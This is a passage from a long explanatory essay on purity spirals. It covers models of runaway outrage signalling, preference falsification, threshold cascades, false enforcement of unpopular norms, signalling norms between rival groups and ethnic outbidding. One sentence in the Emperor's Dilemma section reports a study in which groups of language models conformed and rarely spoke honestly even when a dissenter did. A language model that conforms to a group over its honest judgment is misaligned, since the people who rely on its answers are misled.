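In reality each step should eventually be harder than the last. A third day without food is harder than the first, and someone who gives more and more of her time to a cause has to give up increasingly important things. Suppose the first day's burden on the least committed member is 2.0, the second day adds 2.2, the third 2.4 and so on, and that accusing a different set of people adds no burden. With a harm of 0.5 the limit is 2.41, so the group moves up to three days, a total burden of 6.6, and stops because a fourth day would add 2.6. With a harm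 of 1 the limit is 3.0, and the group reaches five days, a total burden of 12. How far a group goes therefore depends heavily on how badly it treats the people it accuses.

The condition also assumes that outrage at each new level makes the accuser more noticeable. That can't continue for long if 80% of observers already notice her. Where accusing people at a new level itself has a downside, the shrinking gain in attention should stop the escalation sooner than the formula implies.

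The game produces a full purity spiral, unlike the office example or evaporative cooling. It also differs from Habryka's account because the moderates have nowhere to go. If leaving were less of a burden than conforming, a member might leave, and evaporative cooling would then add to the escalation.

### Simulated groups

The formulas assume an infinite population that has already settled into a stable pattern, so Lie-Panis and Dessalles also simulated 200 agents. Each agent could follow up to two others and have up to five followers. At the start, no agent made the display or expressed outrage. Agents occasionally tried something different and learned from the results.

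When the agents couldn't express outrage, at most 75% of them ever made the display. When they could, nearly all of them made it, provided that followers were valuable enough and accusations did enough harm. By default, a follower's value was set at 10 and the harm an accusation did to its target at 30. When accusations did no harm, universal signalling never appeared, even though agents could still lose followers because of what others said about them.

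Outrage was most common while a fair number of agents were still holding out, and it declined but didn't disappear as the last of them gave in. Lie-Panis and Dessalles write on the article's companion website, *Second order signaling and Runaway Signals*, that agents sometimes skipped the display as an experiment, which gave the others someone to attack. A group in which everyone conforms may therefore look fairly calm, and an outsider who measured only outrage could wrongly conclude that the pressure to conform had gone.

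In other runs, the agents could choose among several evenly spaced levels of display. The population climbed from one level to the next, with the most committed agents usually moving first and the least committed last. In a comparison run where accusations did no harm, only the most committed agents made the display, and nobody climbed further.

The run with the clearest steps needed rather extreme settings, in which each accusation harmed its target by 75 times the value of a follower. With more ordinary settings the steps overlap, because the most committed agents start on the next level as soon as nearly everyone has reached the current one. The simulations are good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on an infinite group or on perfect reasoning. They can't show where a real escalation would stop, because Lie-Panis and Dessalles fixed the number of levels in advance and made each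 step equally demanding.

### Would praise have the same effect?

People can also draw attention to their own devotion by praising someone else's. *Why Honor Heroes?* (2024) models this with a similar game, in which members praise whoever made the most intense display among the people they have met. Praising makes a member's own display easier to notice, so the member benefits as long as the extra followers are worth more than what they give up to praise.

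Once praise is easy enough, everyone who makes the display also praises, to avoid being mistaken for someone who doesn't make it. Praise then becomes an obligatory extra burden that gives nobody an advantage over the others.

But people who don't make the display save themselves the effort of praising, and nobody attacks them, so the group stays divided between those who signal and those who don't. In the outrage game, the harm to targets leads reluctant people to signal too. This suggests that a group whose members compete by admiring one another is safer than one whose members compete by denouncing one another, although belonging to the admiring group may still be tiring.

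Animals have something similar to both, which biologists call an amplifier. Bars or contour lines on a bird's feathers, for example, may have evolved because they make damage easier to see. An amplifier can be reliable without burdening the animal, since a bird with ragged feathers gains nothing by drawing attention to them. But unlike a bird's markings, outrage injures its target.

### Whether people use outrage this way

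The game depends on observers treating outrage as a sign that the person expressing it behaves well. Experimental psychologists have found some support for this. Lie-Panis and Dessalles cite *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, as evidence that people judge someone's moral character partly by whether she condemns others' wrongdoing. They also cite later work by Jordan and Rand as evidence that people express outrage to advertise their own good behaviour.

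The assumption that accusers will turn on people who may have done nothing wrong sounds less plausible, but it also has some support. In a 2022 paper, Jordan and Kteily report that people punish for the sake of their reputation even when they question whether the punishment is deserved. An unfair accusation may damage the accuser, but in the model she loses no more by making one than by making a fair accusation. With the numbers above, universal fasting would survive if she lost more by accusing unfairly, but only up to a loss of 0.75. A group that punished unfair accusers harshly could push the loss above that limit and make the fast unstable.

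Hypocrisy is a more serious problem for the model. Someone who eats in secret and denounces others for eating would get the reputation without going hungry. The basic game rules this out because outrage there only makes the accuser's own behavior easier to see. In an extension, observers may follow someone because they heard her express outrage, unless they also catch her eating. Lie-Panis and Dessalles assume that people who catch a hypocrite attack her before they attack anyone else. Hypocrisy then can't be beneficial if being accused does a person more harm than gaining a follower does her good (*h* > *s*).

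The fasting example doesn't meet this condition, because an accusation takes away 0.5 and a follower adds 1. But the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. With these numbers, hypocrites could come out ahead only if they outnumbered the people who really fast by more than about 2.7 to one.

People seem to dislike hypocrites as much as the extension requires. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues found that people judge hypocrites more severely than those who admit to behaving badly, but later work by Sommers and Jordan suggests that the penalty varies a lot from case to case. How easily people can detect hypocrisy should also matter. Villagers may notice a neighbour eating during a fast, but someone's Instagram followers can't see how she treats her customers. If hypocrites rarely get caught, outrage is weak evidence about the person expressing it, and observers should learn to ignore it.

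These experiments support separate links in the argument. They concern how individuals judge and punish, and don't show a group's standard rising from one level to the next because its members attacked those below them. Lie-Panis and Dessalles call their article a proof of concept and don't fit the model to data from any real group. Following a community while a new display spreads through it would be a fairly direct test. If the model is right, people who denounce non-participants should become better known for their own participation, and accusations should peak while many people are still not participating.

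### Other reasons for a universal display

A display that every member of a group makes can still distinguish members from outsiders. Everyone in a street gang may have gone through the same ordeal to join, but many people outside the gang were unwilling to. Because the ordeal kept those people out, members can infer something important about one another. This explanation doesn't depend on outrage, and it probably fits hazing and many initiation rites better than the runaway game does. It would also explain why such rites can stay the same for generations.

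Observers may also know more than an outsider does. If a poor member and a rich one give the same sum, people who know them both will draw different conclusions about their devotion. A ritual that everyone takes part in can also still distinguish people, because some attend far more often than others. Studies cited by Lie-Panis and Dessalles found that frequent attenders are more generous towards other members on average.

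The model covers only displays that come in distinct levels. It is easier to denounce someone for breaking a fast or refusing to sign a petition than for volunteering five hours a week when others volunteer six. Lie-Panis and Dessalles argue that outrage requires clear comparisons, and that committed members may invent all-or-nothing displays so that they can denounce people who fail to make them. If they are right, a group that measures devotion by degrees should be less prone to escalation than one that uses pledges and boycotts.

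The model also does poorly at explaining displays that cost almost nothing. Without outrage, it predicts that a display can be informative only if it costs the least committed more than a follower is worth. Yet *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) points to surveys in which low-cost markers, such as etiquette or a team's colours, work well as signals of commitment. More generally, the biologists Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue in *A general signalling theory* that honest signals are explained by trade-offs, not by costs or handicaps. A spiral that begins with a free hashtag may therefore need a different explanation for its first stage, though the model could still describe what happens once people start attacking those who haven't used it.

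The model also doesn't explain well how a group retreats from an extreme. Lie-Panis and Dessalles say that their game would need additions to explain why many universal displays stay moderate for a long time and others fade. They suggest that a display's meaning can change. People who once saw a refusal to fight as cowardice may come to see it as pacifism, and they may start to see someone who never misses a ritual as closed-minded rather than dedicated. Observers can also start to care about commitment to another group or value. Neither change can happen in the game, because everyone always agrees on what the display means and who deserves to be followed.

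## Why do people enforce a standard they privately reject?

In the fasting example, members denounced others to show that they were fasting themselves. Some of them may have hated the fast but kept it because breaking it would get them attacked. It is less clear why they would attack others for breaking it, since every attack helps to keep the rule in place.

### Preference falsification

Preference falsification occurs when social pressure leads people to publicly express a view they do not privately hold. The economist Timur Kuran modelled it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why some major revolutions surprise everyone, including their leaders.

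In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs reputation against integrity. Supporters of the same side reward one another with company, support and a sense of importance, so joining a larger side brings more rewards. But pretending is unpleasant, and it gets worse the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores how her choice affects which side wins, because one person among thousands has almost no influence on the outcome.

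Suppose, with invented numbers, that publicly supporting or opposing a rule earns a person 10 points multiplied by the share of the group on the same side. Ben mildly dislikes the rule and loses 2 points if he pretends to like it. Carla detests it and loses 6. If everyone else supports the rule, Carla gets 4 points for supporting it and nothing for opposing it alone, so she supports it, and so does Ben. Carla would openly oppose the rule if support fell below 80%, and Ben would if it fell below 60%.

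Until then, Ben and Carla each think the other supports the rule. If Ben came to detest it as much as Carla does, nobody would notice, even though the group would be closer to abandoning it.

In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population agrees completely with the opposition, but nobody supports it in public. The government would lose all its support if people came to believe that more than 15% backed the opposition, so this fifth could bring it down by speaking up together, but none of them wants to go first. Growing discontent may therefore have no visible effect for years, until some minor event makes a few people lose patience and the rest follow.

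Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found the country stable and his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. The revolution looked inevitable afterwards because it had exposed grievances that people had hidden. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for the sudden fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments.

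Information cascades are a rival explanation for such collapses. The review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes Lohmann's study of five cycles of protests in Leipzig, which treats the fall of East German communism as one such cascade. In a cascade, people learn how bad the regime is from the size of the crowds, whereas in Kuran's account they already know this and learn only that it has become safer to say so. Both could easily happen at once.

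Kuran's theory is also hard to test, because almost any surprising collapse can look like the end of a long pretence. The messages of support that Nathan Taylor received after telling his story fit the theory, but some of the knitters who sent them may just have felt sorry for him. Anonymous surveys taken before a collapse would be better evidence, because they should already show widespread opposition if Kuran is right.

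### How one person can decide the outcome

Carla and Ben differ in how many others must speak up before they do. Granovetter (1978) called this number a threshold in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* and illustrated it with a riot. Some people will riot when nobody else does, while respectable citizens may wait until nearly everyone has joined.

Thresholds work the same way for enforcing a rule. In a hypothetical group of ten, the first person will denounce offenders even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. The second joins in once one other person is doing it, the third once two are, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine others. When the first person starts, the second joins her, then the third, and so on until all ten are enforcing the rule.

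If we raise the second person's threshold from 1 to 2, the first person still starts enforcing, but no one joins her because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet an observer would probably conclude that the first group was full of zealots and that the second was easygoing apart from one member.

The second group could also end up with ten enforcers. If all ten people were already enforcing the rule for some other reason, each would see nine others doing it and continue. So the same people, with the same private views, can settle at one enforcer or ten, depending on how many enforce the rule at the start.

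Universal enforcement can also unravel in either group. Suppose the first person leaves, and that people stop as readily as they start. Each of the remaining nine now sees only eight others enforcing the rule, so the person who needs nine stops. Then the person who needs eight stops, and so on until nobody enforces it.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to join. For every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than *L* people must have a threshold of *L* or lower. The second group fails this condition at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

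They also found that this sensitivity to one person largely disappears if people are slightly unpredictable. In their simulations, agents usually followed their thresholds but occasionally joined in or stopped by mistake. Suppose the most reluctant person in the second group of ten loses his temper and denounces someone. Two people are now enforcing the rule, which brings in the two whose threshold is 2. Even if he then calms down, the three remaining enforcers are enough to bring in the next person, and soon everyone has joined. Real people lose their tempers, so a single missing person probably matters less than the example suggests.

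### The Emperor's Dilemma

Thresholds describe when people join in, but not why someone would enforce a rule they dislike. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) begins with Andersen's fable of an emperor whose subjects pretend to admire clothes that don't exist. The pretence ends when a child laughs, as it should if people only imagine that others would punish them. However, in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a lone dissenter rarely persuaded groups of language models to speak honestly. Centola and colleagues argue that some unpopular norms are harder to break because the people pretending to support them really do punish dissenters.

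Centola and colleagues argue that true believers despise anyone who conforms just to fit in. A new student who drinks heavily to look cool risks being called a poser if others guess why he drinks. People also tend to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts, so someone who is pretending wants to prove he is sincere. Mocking students who stay sober is an easy way to do that. The researchers call this false enforcement. Outrage here signals belief in the rule, rather than compliance with it as in the runaway game.

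They simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the main experiment, five agents are true believers, who always comply with the norm. The other 995 privately oppose it, with convictions spread evenly from just above 0 to 0.38. Each agent decides separately whether to comply and whether to pressure its neighbours. Opponents can also pressure their neighbours to break the norm.

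The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. An opponent of the norm with conviction *S* complies if the pressure is greater than *S*. It also enforces the norm if the pressure is greater than *S* + *K*, where *K* is the added burden of enforcing, set at 0.125. For example, an opponent with a conviction of 0.2 complies if two of its eight neighbours enforce the norm and none enforce the opposite, because the pressure is 0.25. If three enforce the norm, the pressure rises to 0.375, which is above the enforcement threshold of 0.325, so the opponent starts enforcing it too.

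Agents who act on their real beliefs instead enforce if *S* × *W* is greater than *K*, where *W* is the share of neighbours doing what the agent disapproves of. True believers have a conviction of 1, so they enforce only when at least two of their eight neighbours break the norm. As the norm spreads, believers therefore stop enforcing it, while pretenders come under increasing pressure to enforce it.

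At the start, all the opponents break the norm and nobody enforces it. If every agent can see every other, five believers create a pressure of only about 0.005. Even the most timid opponent needs more than 0.125 before it will enforce the norm, so the norm doesn't spread. It also fails if the believers are scattered around the grid. A lone believer puts a pressure of exactly 0.125 on each neighbour, which makes some of them comply but is just too little to make any of them enforce the norm.

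If the five believers live side by side, however, some opponents have three of them as neighbours. That is enough pressure to make about two-thirds of opponents enforce the norm, which adds to the pressure on the agents beyond them. The norm spreads across the grid, and once opponents are enforcing it, the believers can stop. Adding five opponents as stubborn as the believers didn't prevent this.

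Random long-distance ties made it harder for false enforcement to spread, although they usually help information and diseases spread. False enforcement declined once more than about 1% of ties were random, and it never spread when more than 10% were. On the regular grid, two agents who aren't neighbours can still have three neighbours in common, so three enforcers can put pressure on both. Random ties break up this overlap. They also let agents see more of the wider population, where hardly anyone supports the norm.

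In this model, a group divided into tight circles is more vulnerable than one whose members can all see one another. The evidence from real groups is less clear. Centola and colleagues cite Kitts's study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, in which local contact gave residents a more accurate idea of how others behaved. This was because people admitted their lapses to close friends, which the simulated agents can't do.

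Sincere belief can also undermine the norm. In another experiment, opponents who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They then stopped enforcing it, because they no longer had any disbelief to hide and their new convictions were too weak to make them enforce it on principle. This reduced the pressure on the opponents who were still pretending, and eventually two-thirds of the population refused to comply. The result depends on the converts' convictions being weak, since converts as committed as the original believers would have started enforcing the norm again as soon as their neighbours broke it.

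A norm's stability may also depend on how the group treats people who won't enforce it. Kułakowski and Dydejczyk (2018), in *The norm game*, simulated agents who could break a norm or punish others for breaking it. The norm either held or failed almost completely, depending on how willing the agents were to break it at the start. This split appeared only if agents who declined to punish an offender became offenders themselves. Under that rule, adding potential punishers weakened the norm, probably because each one who declined to punish became another offender. A group that treats people who won't enforce a norm as offenders may frighten some of them into complying, but it may also turn others into opponents.

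### Marking down the honest taster

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, 2009) tested whether people enforce views they don't hold. In their first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and C was the same wine with vinegar in it. Each student believed five others were rating the wines too, but a computer supplied the others' ratings. The four tasters who went before the student praised A and gave B very low marks, mostly lower than those they gave C. The last taster, who went after the student, rated A and B equally highly.

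The students then graded the other tasters' ability. Half, chosen at random, believed the grades they gave would be private, and the other half believed everyone would see them.

Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 followed the majority at least part of the way and rated B below A. These conformists gave the lone dissenter better grades than they gave the majority when grading in private, but worse grades when grading in public. Students who hadn't conformed didn't favour the majority in either case. If the conformists had come to believe that B was worse, they should have marked the dissenter down in private too.

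The second experiment used an academic text instead of wine. Willer and colleagues gave 76 students a passage from a hoax article that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible, and attributed it to a Harvard professor. On a scale where an A is worth 4 and a D is worth 1, the 16 students who rated the passage privately gave it 1.56 on average. The other 60, who rated it publicly after seeing four favourable reviews, gave it 2.73. As in the wine experiment, those who had praised it gave the majority higher grades than a lone critic when their grades were public, but graded both about equally in private.

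The third experiment tested whether observers believe false enforcement is sincere. Another 45 students read about a member of a discussion group who had publicly praised the same passage. Half learned that he had also graded two other members for competence, giving a fellow admirer of the passage 8 out of 10 and a critic 3. The rest learned that he had given both a 5. When asked what he privately thought of the passage, the first half guessed 7.7 out of 10 on average and the second half 6.3. Students who disliked the passage themselves were no more suspicious of him than the others were.

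These experiments are fairly good evidence that some people will publicly mark down a person they privately agree with. But they were small, and the key comparison in the first one involved 27 conformists split between two conditions. The statistical test also treats each student's five grades as largely independent, though four are for near-identical tasters, so the result is probably less certain than it looks.

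The motive is also less clear. In the public condition the students graded first, so those who flattered the majority may just have hoped for good grades in return. Punishing the dissenter also had no downside for them, and Willer and colleagues expect fewer people would do it if it did. In a pilot study with 18 students, the simulated majority praised the vinegary wine, and the students refused to go along. People may need some doubt about their own judgement, or much stronger pressure, before they will enforce a view they reject.

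*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a later experiment in which people played a game where contributing money to a common fund harmed both the contributor and the group. People contributed more when they could punish one another, and in a second experiment most participants thought it socially inappropriate not to contribute. However, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) reports that participants mainly punished partners who had taken advantage of their cooperation, and didn't punish behaviour merely for being uncommon. A harmful norm may therefore need to resemble a useful one, as contributing to a common fund does, before people will punish others for breaking it.

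### Why the standard doesn't rise

Preference falsification can keep a standard in place after most people have stopped believing in it, and false enforcement can make the punishments harsh, but neither makes the standard stricter. The government and the opposition in Kuran's model never change their positions. Agents in the Emperor's Dilemma either comply or don't, so once everyone complies, no one can go further.

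Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's later book on the subject, points out that it explains little about how pressure groups form. The founder of a group that promotes a position of 100 could admit only people with private views between 90 and 100, or everyone above 50. Much depends on whether the group's position comes from its members' private views or from the pressure it puts on them. A theory of purity spirals would have to explain how a group that admitted everyone above 50 comes to expel people at 80.

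A purity spiral requires members to gain by being stricter than one another, and they might gain by looking more sincere. If most members give a dissenter 3 out of 10, a nervous member might give him a 1 to look more sincere, or attack someone else for giving him a 5. People who privately reject the standard would then help raise it. This is a conjecture, and the experiments by Willer and colleagues couldn't have tested it, because a student who graded in public always went first and had no harsher grade to beat. It would be simple to repeat the wine tasting with the student grading last.

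## What happens inside a group when it competes with other groups?

The fasting group had no rivals for its land or recruits, so members gained and lost only by comparison with one another. A rival makes loyal allies more valuable, which gives members more reason to prove their loyalty. It also makes waste more dangerous, because a group that uses its strength on displays has less left to compete with.

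The runaway game gives some idea of how strong the pull towards display could be. In the earlier example, each further day of fasting was harder than the last, and with a harm of 0.5 per accusation the group stopped at three days. If a war doubles the value of a follower from 1 point to 2, the most a further day can add to the least committed member's burden rises from 2.41 to 4, and the group continues to ten days. The game leaves out the effect of hunger on fighting, although a group that had fasted for ten days would be unlikely to win a war.

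### Telling friends from enemies

Competition between groups can also create new displays of membership. In *Parochial cooperation and the emergence of signalling norms*, Przepiorka and Diekmann (2021) ask why societies expect people to follow wasteful or harmful practices, such as elaborate tattoos, obstructive clothing and life-threatening contests. They argue that when groups compete for scarce resources, people need to tell friends from foes, and can do so by looking for a practice that only members follow. These practices, which they call signalling norms, make parochial cooperation possible, meaning cooperation with members of one's own group but not with outsiders. Przepiorka's *Signaling Norms* adds milder examples, including table manners, jargon and a sense of humour.

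In their account, following the norm commits a person to the group, whereas the office worker who stayed late was revealing a quality he already had. Other gangs are unlikely to accept a man with his gang's emblem tattooed on his face, so his own gang has a reason to trust him, even if he is no braver than anyone else.

In *Signals of belonging*, Macanovic, Tsvetkova, Przepiorka and colleagues (2024) simulated how such a norm might begin. They imagine two bands of hunter-gatherers in conflict over the same habitat. Some hunters approach a camp where nobody recognises them. They could be members of the band bringing back meat after a long absence, or outsiders who may have come to raid. A dialect or tattoo that the other band can't copy would show whether they belong.

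The simulation models this as a trust game. One player, the truster, decides whether to trust another, the trustee. If she refuses, both get 20 points. If she trusts a member of her own group, both get 40. If she trusts an outsider, he will cheat her and leave her with 5, because he gets 35 for cheating and only 30 for honesty. Before she decides, the trustee can give up *c* points to display his group's marker, which outsiders can neither copy nor recognise.

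A truster's best choice depends on α, the share of the people she meets who belong to her own group. Trusting everyone earns her 40α + 5(1 − α) on average, which exceeds the guaranteed 20 only if α is above 15/35, or about 43%.

In a smaller group, therefore, members trust nobody, not even one another. A truster loses nothing by making an exception for people who display the marker. A trustee who displays it gains 20 points whenever he meets a fellow member who recognises it, so displaying it is worthwhile if *c* is less than 20αγ, where γ is the share of his group that recognises it. In a group that makes up 30% of the population, a marker with a *c* of 3 points is worthwhile once more than half the members recognise it. If all of them do, a marker is worthwhile at any *c* below 6.

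Members of a 70% majority do better by trusting everyone, and occasionally being cheated, than by trusting only people who display the marker, because they would then turn away every fellow member who doesn't display it yet. Insisting on the marker becomes worthwhile only when about 68% of the group already display it, but few people will take the trouble to display a marker that nobody looks for.

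Macanovic and colleagues ran this game with 500 agents, who copied more successful members of their own group and occasionally tried something new at random. Markers that took points from their users spread in most of the minorities that could bear the loss, but rarely in majorities. Markers that took no points spread in some majorities too. Chance also mattered. When agents seldom tried new things, a 30% minority adopted a 3-point marker in only 5 of 20 runs.

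Groups that adopted a costly marker generally ended up better off, unlike the fasting group. But a free marker could harm a small minority, because the majority adopted it too and stopped trusting outsiders. With the payoffs above, members of a 20% minority average 26 points per game when neither group uses markers, mostly by cheating the trusting majority. They average 24 when both groups use them.

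"Minority" here means people who seldom meet others from their own group. When members of the larger minorities met one another more often, they used the marker less. A sect scattered across a hostile city therefore has more use for a costly marker than a sect of the same size in its own remote valley.

Parochial cooperation, in which people help only their own group, may be hard to displace once it appears. *Strategy Assortativity and the Evolution of Parochialism* (2021) models a population in which people who behave alike tend to meet. Someone who helps only her own group gets the same benefits from these meetings as someone who helps everybody, and she saves effort by not helping outsiders. If the tendency is strong enough, evolution in the model always favours parochialism.

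The experimental evidence for all this is indirect. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann tested a related game in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland and got similar results in all three. But the signal in that game separated people who wanted to keep cooperating from people tempted to cheat once, so the experiments didn't test markers of group membership.

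### What if outsiders recognise the marker?

Macanovic and colleagues also let outsiders recognise a marker and refuse to trust anyone who displayed it. Costly norms still emerged, but in fewer minorities, because the smallest groups couldn't withstand the discrimination. Such groups may do better with signals that the intended audience understands and others miss, such as in-jokes. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) calls these covert signals. A purity spiral is probably less likely in a group that has to hide its displays, since few people see them.

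Hostility between groups can also make a visible marker of group membership more useful, because it protects people from accidental attacks by their own side (*Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation*).

*The origin and function of arbitrary signals* argues that outsiders' contempt is what makes a declaration of loyalty convincing. Its examples include men who grew their hair long in the 1960s and Americans who claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen. Many other people looked down on them, and by accepting this they showed how much they valued belonging. If this is right, a member could prove greater loyalty by saying something that outsiders find even more contemptible. Members might also need new displays once outsiders got used to the old ones, as they eventually did with long hair.

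This would produce moral outbidding. The trust game can't, because a trustee there either belongs to the group or doesn't, so a second tattoo would add nothing once the first had shown membership. But members can always show more commitment, and Przepiorka's more recent definition of signalling norms covers both belonging and commitment. Rivalry therefore seems more likely to start a spiral when members doubt how far they can rely on one another than when they only need to recognise one another.

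A standard could also rise because outsiders learned to fake the marker, forcing the group to adopt one that is harder to fake. Banks add security features to their notes for the same reason. This wouldn't be a purity spiral, because no member gains by exceeding the others.

### When war punishes the display

Holdahl and Wu (2021), in *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms*, modelled how displays might affect which of two populations survives a war. Both populations contain high types and low types, and high types are better suited to their surroundings than low types. People in each population pair up, perhaps to mate or find food, and everyone does better with a high-type partner.

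In one population, high types can identify themselves with a costly signal and pair with one another. In the other, nobody can signal, so people pair at random. Holdahl and Wu's example of a costly signal is the tattoos of ancient Polynesian warriors, which were extremely painful and could cause fatal infections.

In the main example, 20% of each population starts out as high types. A high type reproduces at a rate of 1.15 with a high-type partner and 0.90 with a low-type one. High types who use the signal always have high-type partners, but signaling lowers their rate by 0.10, to 1.05. In the population without signals, high types start at an average of 0.95, because most of their partners are low types.

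The signalling population therefore grows faster at first and, according to the equations, is about 40% larger after ten generations. But high types are gradually taking over the other population too. Once they make up more than 60% of it, they reproduce faster than the high types who signal, and by about generation 21 their population is larger. Eventually almost everyone in both populations is a high type, so the signal no longer distinguishes anyone, but it still slows reproduction in the population that uses it.

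Holdahl and Wu then add a war to their model, in which each person kills a fixed number of enemies per generation. If the war starts after the population without signals has pulled ahead, the signalling population always loses. If it starts earlier, the signalling population can win, provided the fighting is fierce enough to destroy the enemy before its faster growth closes the gap. A less burdensome signal and a smaller initial share of high types both improve the signalling population's chances.

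If low types signal too, the signal is just a burden on the population. That population can win only under extreme assumptions, for example if signalling kills off the low types almost immediately. The strongest theoretical reason to expect rivalry to restrain a purity spiral is that universal signalling makes a group weaker than a rival that doesn't signal.

But the restraint acts on the population and gives no individual a reason to stop signalling. A high type who gave up the signal would get a low-type partner and reproduce at 0.90 instead of 1.05. High types therefore keep signalling even when there are hardly any low types left to avoid. Each would still do better by getting the tattoo even if their population were certain to be defeated.

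The tattoo sorts people within a population, and its benefit disappears as the low types do. The marker in the trust game doesn't lose its benefit this way, because there are always outsiders to keep out. Holdahl and Wu didn't test their model on Polynesian history, and its results take many generations to appear. People who can see that they are losing may abandon a custom much sooner, or join the other side.

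### Judging people who help the enemy

Groups can also differ in how they judge people, and one way of judging may spread while another declines. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models this with a game in which each person can give up *c* to provide someone else with a larger benefit *b*. When groups compete in the model, everyone helps people with a good reputation and refuses to help the rest. Each group judges a person by how she treated somebody else.

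Kessinger and colleagues compared four main norms. Under all four, it is good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. The norms differ on how to treat a person with a bad reputation.

| Norm | Helping a person with a bad reputation | Refusing to help that person |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Scoring | Good | Bad |

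Under Stern Judging, anyone who helps an offender becomes an offender too. Jen Arnall-Culliford's apology for having spoken to Nathan Taylor at a festival makes sense under this norm, but not under Simple Standing, which doesn't treat helping an offender as an offence.

Two groups then competed for members. Within each group, gossip gave everyone the same opinions, but the groups could disagree. Occasionally, someone compared her payoff with another person's and might switch to that person's group. The group using Stern Judging generally won, even when it started with less than half the population, unless its starting share was too small.

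Stern Judging's advantage over Simple Standing came from how the groups judged each other. When the two groups were equally large, each approved of about 96% of its own members. But the Simple Standing group approved of 83% of the Stern Judging group, which approved of only 75% of the Simple Standing group. Members of the Stern Judging group therefore received help from outsiders more often than they gave it, and others joined them.

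The result requires members to share their opinions. When each person judged others privately, Stern Judging did poorly and Simple Standing beat the other norms over a range of benefits. Stern Judging could also lose to Shunning if helping brought little benefit, for example only twice what the helper gave up. Shunning's victory might not last, though, because people who never help anyone can invade as it spreads. Stern Judging became stronger when people dealt mainly with their own group, because they had fewer chances to help outsiders who wouldn't help them back.

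Stern Judging's success can reduce cooperation overall. When both groups used it, each approved of 97% of its own members but only 47% of the other group's. Occasional mistakes were enough to cause this gap, even though nobody in the model was biased against outsiders. If one group wrongly decides that Dev is bad, it condemns everyone who helps him, while the other group condemns everyone who refuses to. Each of these judgements leads to more disagreements, until one group's opinion of someone in the other is close to random. Dividing a Stern Judging population into two groups reduced cooperation from 93% to 71%, and cooperation collapsed when there were enough groups.

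Other models give less reason to expect stern groups to prevail. In the simulations in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017), strict norms first eliminated the people who never helped, and then most of the population gradually moved to tolerant norms. Strictness was necessary at the start, because cooperation never emerged without certain intolerant norms. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) found that which norms best promote cooperation depends on the size of the community.

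*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes how cooperation can collapse when people's norms evolve along with their behaviour. People who behave alike get the same payoffs even if their norms differ, so the norms drift at random, sometimes to ones that can't sustain cooperation. The paper also discusses an experiment which found that people vary a lot in the norms they use. Stern Judging's victories therefore show what could happen under fairly specific conditions, but are weak grounds for predicting which real groups will win.

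Stern Judging is harsh, but it never gets stricter. It could still contribute to a purity spiral, because it gives ambitious members more people to denounce. They can denounce the offender, then the people who helped him, and then the people who helped those helpers.

### Competing for the same supporters

Outbidding between groups occurs when rival organisations take more extreme positions to win over the same people. The competitors are parties or armed groups, whereas in a purity spiral they are members of one group.

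Political scientists developed the idea to explain ethnic conflict. Two influential accounts are *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), by Rabushka and Shepsle, and *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), by Horowitz. If people vote only for parties of their own ethnic group, a party gains nothing by appealing to another group, but it can easily lose votes to a rival from its own group that calls any compromise a betrayal.

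A simple example shows how far this competition could go. Suppose there are two equally large ethnic groups. One group's voters are spread evenly from 0, meaning full compromise, to 10, and the other's from 0 to −10. Two parties competing for everyone's votes would both settle near 0. But if nobody votes across the divide, a party at 2 loses to a rival at 4, which attracts everyone above 3, or 70% of the group. The parties keep outbidding each other until they reach 5. A party that then moved to 7 would attract only the 40% of voters above 6 if its rival stayed at 5.

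Competition for votes therefore makes both sides more extreme, but only up to each group's own midpoint. For them to go further, the voters would have to change. If everyone below 3 gave up on politics, for example, the midpoint would move to 6.5. This is also evaporative cooling, except that people leave an electorate rather than a group's membership.

The political scientist Kanchan Chandra argues that ethnic parties needn't destabilise a democracy. In the outbidding models, each voter has one ethnic identity, but in India the same person may identify by language, religion, caste or region. A party that takes an extreme position on religion may lose voters who share its religion but care more about their language. Chandra holds that institutions that encourage several identities can reverse outbidding, while those that restrict politics to one identity make democracy less stable. This fits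 well with Haynes's remark that purity spirals begin when a community fixes on a single value.

Voters may also care about something other than how extreme a party is. Chandra's *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed* describes voters who count how many members of their ethnic group hold positions in each party and prefer the party with the most. A party can win these voters by promoting members of their group, without hardening its demands. But Chandra made the argument about several identities in 2005, before the Hindu nationalist BJP won parliamentary majorities in 2014 and 2019, so India is now a less reassuring example.

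### Whether rivalry makes militants more violent

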